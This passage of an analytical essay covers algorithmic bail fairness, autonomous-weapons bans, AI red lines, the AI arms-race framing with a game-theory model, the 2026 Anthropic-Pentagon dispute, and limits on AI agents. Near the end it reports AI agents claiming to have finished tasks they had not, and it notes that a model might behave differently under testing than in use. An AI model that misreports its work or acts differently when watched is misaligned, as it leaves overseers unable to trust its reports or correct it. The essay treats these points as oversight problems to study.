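Huq means his right to address discrimination and privacy too, and statistical calibration isn't enough for that. Suppose a bail program gives every defendant either a 50 or a 10 per cent chance of missing court, and the court detains those who score 50. In one group of 200 people, 150 score 50 per cent, and in another group of 200, 50 do. The scores are accurate for both groups. But in the first group 120 people would have appeared, and the court detains 75 of them, or 62.5 per cent. In the second, 160 would have appeared, and it detains 25 of them, or about 16 per cent.

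Researchers proved in 2016 and 2017 that this kind of conflict is usually unavoidable when the groups actually miss court at different rates and the predictions are imperfect. A human judge faces it too, so it isn't an argument against machines, but somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept and answer for that choice. Calibration also doesn't reveal individual mistakes. The program's scores may be right on average even if it has confused a defendant with another man of the same name.

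### Reasons, a hearing and mercy

Supporters of a right to a human decision often raise three objections at once: the machine has no proper reasons, it doesn't hear the person concerned, and it can't show mercy. These objections tend to apply together in war, but in civilian life one can apply without the others, as in bail decisions and the triage of patients for a ventilator.

Suppose a judge detains a man because she dislikes his accent, while a program would have detained him because he has missed court twice. The judge has acted for a bad reason. The program has no motives, but missing court is a relevant ground, and lawmakers can debate in public whether it should count. The defendant can reasonably ask that the grounds for detaining him be good ones and that he be told them. It matters much less whether the decision-maker cared about them. Similarly, a triage program that ranks patients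 by their chance of survival doesn't value their lives, but the committee that wrote the rule presumably did, and a tired doctor might favour a patient she knows.

In the bail case, the strongest objection is that a program can't give the defendant a hearing. A woman may have missed court because she was in hospital, and a program that only counts missed dates can't take that into account. But having a human decide doesn't guarantee a hearing either. In 2018 a US appeals court described bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, that often lasted seconds, with officials telling the people under arrest not to speak. The woman needs somebody who will listen and can change the decision. A program might one day read her explanation and revise its score, but that wouldn't let her argue that the rule itself was wrong, and Asaro counts being able to do so as part of due process.

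Triage leaves little room for a hearing, because the patient may be unconscious and the doctors may have only minutes. Relatives could still point out that the program has the wrong medical history, and the public could comment on the triage rule before an emergency. Even war allows something like a hearing, because a soldier who raises his hands is asking the enemy to treat him differently. Heyns doubted that robots could recognise a surrender.

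A merciful judge might release a man whose risk score is slightly too high because his mother is dying. But officials who can be lenient can also be harsh, as some American judges were to Black defendants. Lawmakers could keep most of the mercy by letting judges overrule the program only in the defendant's favour, although judges might still be kinder to some groups than to others. Mercy has hardly any place in triage, because giving a ventilator to one patient out of pity takes it from another. It is easiest to defend in war, where Lussu could spare his enemy without directly causing anyone else's death.

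The right to a hearing is therefore the part of the dignity argument against autonomous weapons that applies best to public administration. It supports a right to appeal to a person with real authority, but not a rule that a human must make every initial decision. Such a rule might do harm. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues estimated from New York bail records that an algorithm could have cut failures such as missed court dates by up to a quarter without detaining more people, or detained about two-fifths fewer people without more failures. These were simulations, and judges might know things that the records leave out. But wrongful detention also harms a person's dignity, and may lead to the loss of a job.

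### Banning weapons before anyone has them

Asaro and the campaign wanted a treaty before armies fielded autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* based its case partly on dignity, and described the campaign's aim as a ban on development, production and use. In *The need for a preemptive prohibition on fully autonomous weapons* (2014), campaigners called these weapons a new method of warfare that "should never come into existence". Heyns wanted only a moratorium on development and more openness about how states review new weapons, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reported that he told the Human Rights Council the question deserved "a collective pause worldwide".

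The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban was unworkable because autonomous weapons would inevitably arrive in small steps. Asaro replied that electric cars had existed for a century, yet few people in 2012 would have said they would inevitably take over. Countries have since pushed hard for electric cars, which helps his case by showing that policy affects which technologies spread. He also noted that the treaty against landmines hasn't eliminated them but has made them harder to sell and use.

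Compliance with the ban Asaro proposes would be harder to check than compliance with a landmine ban, because his would prohibit a way of deciding to use force, whatever the weapon. An armed drone that needs approval for each attack and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. Heyns acknowledged that combinations of multipurpose technologies are difficult to restrict. He suggested that weapons should record what they do, and that officials should review the recording whenever a weapon kills someone. This would help armies that want to obey the rules, but others could withhold the recordings.

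Campaigners often cite the treaties on chemical weapons and blinding lasers as precedents, as the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) did. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, doubt the comparison. They complain that the letter doesn't make clear what an "autonomous weapon" is, since existing missiles can already match radar signals or images to a stored description of a target. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, lists dangerous chemicals by name, and its inspectors can visit the factories. The ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent, because states agreed it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely, and it has no inspectors. But it forbids only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and armies had little need for those, whereas many want autonomous weapons.

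### Red lines and superintelligence

Two appeals in the autumn of 2025 sought similar prohibitions for AI in general. In September more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross. The call leaves the list to governments, but its organisers gave examples, including autonomous weapons, letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and building systems that copy themselves without permission.

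In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

| | Weapons campaign | Red lines | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
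| Whom it would bind | States and their armed forces | States, and through them companies and users | Mainly the few companies and states able to build it |
| What it would forbid | Weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control | A list of uses and behaviours, still to be agreed | Developing AI of a certain ability |
| When it would end | Never, on the dignity argument | The call sets no end | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
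| How to check | Records of attacks, which armies control | Tests of AI systems for dangerous behaviour; much harder for secret uses | Monitoring large data centres and chips |

Dignity plays a much smaller part in the newer appeals. Asaro would keep a ban on autonomous weapons even if they never made a mistake, whereas the superintelligence statement would let people build the technology once they knew how to control it and wanted it. This makes the statement easier to accept for people with no moral objection to machines making decisions, but how long the ban lasts then depends on who judges whether the conditions are met.

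A ban on superintelligence might be easier to verify than a ban on autonomous weapons in one respect, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. But nobody knows in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a treaty would probably have to limit computing power, and lower the limit as developers learned to train more capable models with less.

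Neither appeal had led to a binding international agreement by the autumn of 2026. The closest thing to enforceable red lines is the EU's AI Act, which has banned a short list of practices since February 2025, including certain kinds of social scoring and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. These bans bind companies and public bodies in the EU but don't apply to military systems. They are also much narrower than what the two appeals call for, so violations are easier to identify.

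The organisers of the red-lines call gave governments about fifteen months to agree on the whole list. Diplomats had already spent far longer on autonomous weapons, which were one item on the list, and in November 2026 they extended their talks by two years.

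## The AI arms race metaphor

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons also argued that if one major power built them, its rivals would have to follow. In 2015 AI researchers popularized this warning about an "AI arms race". Ten years later, politicians and companies were using the idea of an AI race to argue that governments should help speed up AI development and regulate it less.

### From a warning to a slogan

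The Future of Life Institute announced its open letter on autonomous weapons on 28 July 2015, at an AI conference. GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015) credits the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories wrote that humanity had to decide "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". Because autonomous weapons need no rare materials, the signatories expected every major army to mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords to buy them on the black market. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

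The wording was loose from the start. The signatories wanted to ban one kind of weapon, but they described the danger as both a "global AI arms race" and a "military AI arms race." A reader who remembered only the first phrase could easily apply it to non-military AI such as chatbots.

Talk of an AI race was already common. CSET's *Mainframes* describes a search of more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a contest of any kind, including between companies. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. The count doesn't show whether the letter influenced these trends.

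In 2017 the institute published the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines for AI that researchers and others had agreed at a conference in California. The eighteenth was that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". A separate principle dealt with companies that might neglect safety in a race to build AI. In *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Dan Weld complained that the principle about weapons had no "operational form". Each side in an arms race can say that it is only improving its weapons' accuracy and that the other should relax.

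On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that "whoever becomes the leader" in artificial intelligence "will become the ruler of the world". Many people quoted this as a declaration that the race had begun. But Meyer (2017) reports in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin also called a monopoly undesirable and promised to share Russia's know-how if it took the lead. There was no particular reason to believe the promise, but his warning about monopoly got much less attention than his remark about ruling the world.

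American officials then used the phrase to ask for more money and faster work. In April 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official who wanted more investment in AI, said, "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." In October 2020 Will Roper, who ran weapons buying for the US Air Force, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

By 2025 people were describing almost everything connected with AI as a race. The US Senate held a hearing on computing and innovation called "Winning the AI Race". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defended limits on chip exports to China, arguing that democracies needed better models. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes a contest to build the infrastructure and foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems) and to write the rules for them. Some of the competitors are companies,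 and most of what the competitors build is not weaponry.

The phrase also kept its military meaning. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", as the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame notes.

### A race without weapons

Another line of work on an "AI arms race" is older than the open letter and is not about weapons. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. It cites work on superintelligence and related risks but none on autonomous weapons, so the phrase probably came from everyday use.

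The model has n teams. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes capability matter more and recklessness less.

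Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s·e more than losing to it, so the gain is

ε · s · e / μ.

The team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. It has a 1/n chance of winning, so the cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal:

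s = μ / (e · n), or s = 1 if μ is at least e · n.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When two teams have full enmity (e = 1) and capability matters as much as safety (μ = 1), each chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

Information changes this. Say that the teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6:

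- *Neither team knows any capability.* Both choose a safety level of 0.5. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.
- *Each team knows only its own.* The formula is now s = c / (e·n − e + 1), which here is half the team's capability. The stronger team chooses 0.45 and wins, and the chance of disaster is 55 per cent.
- *Both teams know both.* The leader's safety is now its lead divided by e, which is 0.3. The weaker team could score 0.6 by dropping every precaution, so the leader cuts its own safety until its score is 0.6 too. The chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

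If the weaker team's capability had been only 0.1, the leader could have chosen 0.8 in the last case, and the chance of disaster would have been 20 per cent. So knowing about a rival is dangerous when the race is close and reassuring when it isn't. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
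|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In a race to build AI, more teams usually make a disaster more likely, because a team that expects to lose anyway risks less by being careless. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

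Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case where nobody knows anything, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test results and can use one another's products, so the last column probably describes the present better.

The model is a simplification with one winner and one moment of danger, in which more safety always means less speed. In practice, a company may lose customers if its AI is unreliable, which gives it some reason to be careful even in a race. The model is most useful for showing which conditions make a race dangerous. Enmity is the easiest of these to change, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects and shared discoveries. Telling people that they are in an arms race seems likely to increase it.

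### What counts as an arms race

In international relations, an arms race has a narrower meaning. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the rivalry itself, and the rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 to 25. At 4.5 per cent a budget doubles in about sixteen years, and at 20 per cent in less than four.

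Scharre takes the military competition seriously but thinks it fails Wallace's test. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Defense Department spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent.

These figures show that military AI spending is small, but Wallace's test is about growth. A programme that takes up 1 per cent of a budget could still be doubling every two years. The growth is also hard to measure, because nobody agrees on what to count. Conn reports that the Pentagon requested $12 billion to $15 billion for AI and autonomous weapons for 2017, two or three times what Bloomberg Government found for 2020. The two figures almost certainly cover different things.

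Total military spending is easier to measure, and some of it is growing quickly. Chatham House (2026) reports that EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier. That is an average increase of about 7 per cent a year before inflation, with much faster growth since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In January 2026 President Trump called for a US military budget of $1.5 trillion for 2027, up from the roughly $900 billion that Congress had just authorised for 2026. That increase would far exceed Wallace's threshold. But China's official budget has been rising by only about 7 per cent a year, and most of the extra American money would go on things other than AI, so if this becomes an arms race, it will be a general military one that includes AI.

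The other objection is that AI is not a weapon. Scharre quotes Heather Roff, who had worked on meaningful human control with Article 36, as writing in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Countries that adopted industrial technology early gained power over the others. From 1830 to 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. So a country has good reason to want to adopt AI quickly. But unlike battleships, which are useful mainly when the enemy has fewer of them, better hospitals benefit a country even if its rival has them too.

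Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likewise treated Putin's remark as the moment when AI reached the forefront of international politics. That is a good description, and it could be true without an arms race. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, wrote in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in Defense One the same year, that the great powers were clearly competing over military AI but that the debate needed different terms.

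### Why some people keep the phrase

Wallace's test may not suit autonomous weapons well. In August 2015 one of the open letter's drafters argued in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* that the parts would be easy to get, noting that a credit-card-sized computer cost $30. If the drafter was right, countries could race to build such weapons without much effect on their budgets. The weapons would also be hard to count, since they may differ from other weapons only in their software.

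Geist (2016) argued in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* that the race had begun long before, because armed forces had paid for much of the research on AI since the field's early days. He wanted researchers to help manage the race, partly through informal talks between experts from rival countries. He also thought that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss some of the riskiest military uses of AI, because these don't select targets. This is a reasonable point against the letter, although a ban that dealt with only part of the problem could still be worth having.

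More recent events give some support to people who speak of an "AI arms race". Chatham House finds that investment in AI with both military and civilian uses is accelerating around the world and that AI companies are working more closely with armed forces. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think that arms race dynamics can already be seen, and that smaller wars speed them up because armies test AI in them and others copy what works.

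Scharre accepts much of this. He prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis used for situations where one state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. The others respond, and all of them may end up worse off even though none wanted to attack. Scharre also allows a looser sense of "arms race" from biology, where predators and prey evolve in response to each other and neither gains a lasting advantage.

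That looser sense fits the speed of combat well. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its enemies handed decisions to machines that made them faster, "even if they're bad". An army that keeps people in charge of each decision might lose to one that doesn't, so both may automate although neither wants to. Stock exchanges have had a similar problem with trading programs that react within milliseconds and sometimes cause sudden crashes, but war has no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading.

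Haste can also make weapons less safe. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Investigators found that the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic effect because of "schedule pressures". That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so developers can cut corners without an arms race, though Scharre expects that an arms race would make the problem worse.

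"Arms race" describes some of the competition in military AI reasonably well, but it is a poor description of OpenAI and Google competing for customers. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that companies measure their success by revenue and market share. It also notes that there are so many statistics on countries' progress that people can support almost any story by choosing among them carefully.

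### The race as an argument against rules

In 2015 the prospect of a race was a reason to restrict AI weapons, but people soon noticed that talk of a race could also help to bring one about. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of such talk from those of an actual race, which could lead people to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They asked how researchers might describe AI in ways that encouraged cooperation instead. Scharre made a similar point about governments in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), and he later advised them to stop claiming that there was an AI arms race, because rivals might cut their own testing in response.

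By 2025 the argument against regulation was explicit. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects examples:

- In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- In March 2025 OpenAI, advising the US government on its AI plans, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".
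- In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. Supporters said that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The ban did not become law.

OpenAI would gain from lighter regulation whether or not it was right about China. That is a reason to check its argument, though not to reject it.

Abiri spends little time on whether "arms race" is the right phrase. He argues that giving up safety rules wouldn't make a country safer even if the race were real, for three reasons. First, leads in AI don't last; the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Second, regulation often does little harm to innovation. Third, without rules, dangerous abilities such as help with making biological weapons become available to everyone, including the country's enemies.

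The argument about short leads is weaker than it looks, because someone who wants to stay ahead could say that a country with a lead of only a few months can't risk any delay. Abiri's evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental rules, and testing an AI model for months before release may not cost as little as making cars cleaner. His last reason is the most persuasive, but it also shows the limits of national rules, since a country that regulates its own companies well is still exposed to dangerous systems from elsewhere.

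A short lead is worth a great deal only if it can become permanent. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine". In outline:

1. AI systems become good enough to do AI research, so whoever is ahead improves faster and pulls further ahead.
2. The leader uses its AI to develop weapons that others can't resist.
3. The leader can then stop every rival's AI programme, by threat or by force.

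Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" sets out the assumptions behind the strong version of the AI race scenario. Although the title calls the race a fiction, he thought it plausible that AI might one day let a leader make its advantage permanent. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether countries are running such a race now, and whether anyone could control what the winner built. People who hold the dominance doctrine assume that the winner could, but if they are wrong, coming first would not be an advantage.

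In an ordinary arms race, the side that builds more weapons is safer than the side that builds fewer. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, wrote in Time in 2023 that in a race to build very advanced AI, the machine might be the only winner. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is likewise worth 0 to every team, including the one that came first.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses this alongside two older dangers. A country that starts a race may lose it. A race may also start a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles, so two sides could each believe they were ahead. Governments might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI to save time, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues note that some experts doubt whether even a superintelligence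 could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, but a government that feared losing its deterrent might still strike early in a crisis.

They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States would be racing alone, and its effort could persuade China to start. They report that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as capable people. The original Manhattan Project is an unfortunate model because its scientists began in fear of a German atomic bomb and carried on after it was clear that Germany didn't have one.

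### The calls to pace AI in 2026

AI laboratories didn't pause when the Future of Life Institute asked them to in 2023. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, made a similar request in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the companies coordinate how fast they develop AI, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

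Amodei still wanted to win. In early 2025 he had written that democracies needed better models than China's "if we want to prevail", and that a temporary lead might become a lasting one. He can consistently hold both views if he thinks that democracies are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead for safety. Abiri's figure of 2 per cent suggests that the lead isn't large, which limits how much of it they can give up.

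In reply, according to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A month earlier he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Trump answered that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

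The race model helps explain why Amodei's first step matters. In the earlier example of two teams with e = 1, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, each team wins half the time in equilibrium and succeeds half the time it wins, so its expected value is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time but would always succeed when it won, so its expected value would double to 0.5.

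But each team could gain by cheating. If one team secretly lowered its safety to about 0.82, it would win two-thirds of the time and raise its expected value to about 0.54. The honest team's expected value would fall to 0.33, and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 12 per cent. A promise isn't enough, because the honest team would discover the cheating too late.

Evaluators inside both companies might notice the change in time. They could report on each company's precautions without revealing how capable its systems were, since in the model the race is more dangerous when a company knows that a rival is close behind. But evaluators can only inspect companies that let them in, and in the model safety is a number someone can check. In practice evaluators may disagree about whether a system is safe, and a company might honestly think it had kept its promise.

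Inspection is harder between countries, since neither the United States nor China is likely to want the other's inspectors in its laboratories. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. Both governments accepted these measures even though one of them was still talking about winning. The measures fall short of an agreement on the pace of AI development, but they resemble the modest steps Scharre recommended for a security dilemma.

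## What weapons ethics offers for delegating decisions to advanced AI

Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for winning the military AI race included an order about contracts that became the centre of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude models write software and analyse documents, and were not designed as weapons. But the two sides were soon arguing about autonomous weapons and taking humans out of the loop, so ideas from the weapons debate had to fit general-purpose AI.

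### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later asked how the armed forces were using Claude, and officials reportedly began to worry that it might try to block uses it disliked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. They asked AI companies to drop their restrictions, and the two sides set out their terms:

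- *The Pentagon* wanted "any lawful use". In its strategy the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, gave officials 180 days to put that phrase into every contract for AI services. Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general.
- *Anthropic* accepted other military uses but kept two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, described the weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

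Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was much weaker than Asaro's. He thought they might be critical for national defence, and objected only that current models weren't reliable enough and the necessary guardrails didn't exist. He also thought surveillance law was out of date. The US government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life. If he is right, limiting AI to "any lawful use" rules out less surveillance than it seems to.

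The Pentagon's terms were consistent with its own rules. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement over the use of force, and a commander can exercise that judgement by deciding to deploy a weapon that then selects targets by itself. Anthropic's exception would therefore have ruled out weapons that the directive permits. The Pentagon also had a fair point that it, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Amodei agreed. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon had put Claude or any similar model into an autonomous weapon, so the argument was about future uses.

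On 27 February, a day after Amodei published his refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of its contracts. The designation rested on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results:

- *California, 27 August.* Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the designation under one statute. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers, as the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains.
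- *Washington, 25 September.* An appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. The majority said that the definition of a supply-chain risk turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals judges did not dispute that the statute in the California case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the other statute doesn't require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought it does.

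The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by late November.

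OpenAI has similar limits in its Pentagon contracts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company says the contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon can apparently accept some restrictions, then, though much depends on who decides whether a particular use breaks them.

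### Limits on target, area and duration

A person who starts an AI agent that works for hours doesn't know exactly what it will do, a problem familiar from autonomous weapons. Since 2021 the Red Cross has recommended that states limit an autonomous weapon's targets, the area and time in which it operates, and the scale of its use. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Limits on area and time help because a commander can't foresee every strike but can know fairly well what is likely to be on a particular stretch of coast in the next two hours.

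Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. For six hours each night, the agent reads invoices, compares them with the company's orders and sends up to 40 payments an hour. The company could set limits much like the Red Cross's:

- *Target.* The agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list.
- *Area.* It can use one bank account and the invoicing system, but not the company's email or its other accounts.
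- *Duration.* It stops after six hours until somebody restarts it.
- *Scale.* It may pay at most £5,000 at a time and £100,000 a night.

If m is the largest payment, r the number of payments an hour, h the hours before anyone checks, and B the cap on the total, the most the company can lose before somebody looks is

L = min(B, m · r · h).

Without the nightly cap, the company could lose 5,000 × 40 × 6 = £1.2 million. Hourly checks would reduce this to £200,000, and the cap alone would reduce it to £100,000. The cap is also cheaper, since nobody has to stay awake. But in a busy month the company may owe more than £100,000 in one night, and some suppliers will have to wait until a person approves the rest.

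The Red Cross recommends limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, whose status is stable. An AI system that pays invoices could similarly be limited to approved suppliers, but a fraudster may send an invoice in a supplier's name with a new account number. The limit should therefore fix the bank account as well as the name, and only a person should be able to change it.

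A spending limit works because money is easy to count. An agent that negotiates contracts or answers patients' questions could do serious harm without spending anything, and its "area" is harder to define. The nearest equivalent is probably the set of tools and records it can use.

### Legal review before use

The treaty article after which the group Article 36 is named requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Directive 3000.09 adds senior reviews before development and before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive them for "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

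A company could review its invoice agent at the same two points. Before anyone builds it, lawyers and accountants could ask whether software may commit the company's money, which records it needs and who will correct its mistakes. The company will have spent little by then, so it can more easily refuse. Before the agent makes real payments, the company could test it on last year's invoices with some false ones mixed in. Reviewers could also approve it only for some purposes, such as repeat orders from old suppliers, just as a weapon may be legal to use in a desert but not in a town.

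Such a review can quickly go out of date. A missile may stay much the same for years, but a software supplier may replace the model inside an agent every few months. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among possible "blockers" and created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. That is at least arguable in a war, where an enemy may move faster, but a company using an agent to pay invoices doesn't face that danger.

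One advantage of software over weapons is that a company can rerun the whole test overnight whenever the model changes. The company could also make the agent's permission to pay expire with each update. Retesting would catch a new model that had become worse at spotting duplicates, but it might miss one that behaved differently during a test than in actual use.

### Responsibility for those who deploy

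In international criminal law, a commander is responsible for his troops' crimes if he had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule doesn't cover machines, because a machine can't commit a crime, but it is a useful model for a finance director who puts an AI agent in charge of payments.

She wouldn't be to blame for every wrong payment, but she would be if she had ignored reports that the agent was paying invoices twice, or had never arranged to receive reports. "Should have known" is the most valuable part of the rule because without it, she would be safest knowing as little as possible. The effective control condition protects the people below her. A clerk who receives the agent's warnings but can't stop it isn't its commander and shouldn't become a moral crumple zone.

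She also can't rely on what the agent reports about itself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test in which some AI agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't. She would do better to have somebody compare the bank's statement with the company's orders.

Baum and colleagues propose a broader responsibility called strict moral answerability. The person who deploys an agent must explain and justify how she set it up, even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. This extends Kiener's argument about the blameless lorry driver. Strict answerability would suit a supplier who nearly went bankrupt because the agent misread his invoice. He may not need someone to blame, but he can fairly expect an explanation from somebody other than the agent.

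### Control at design, authorisation and operation

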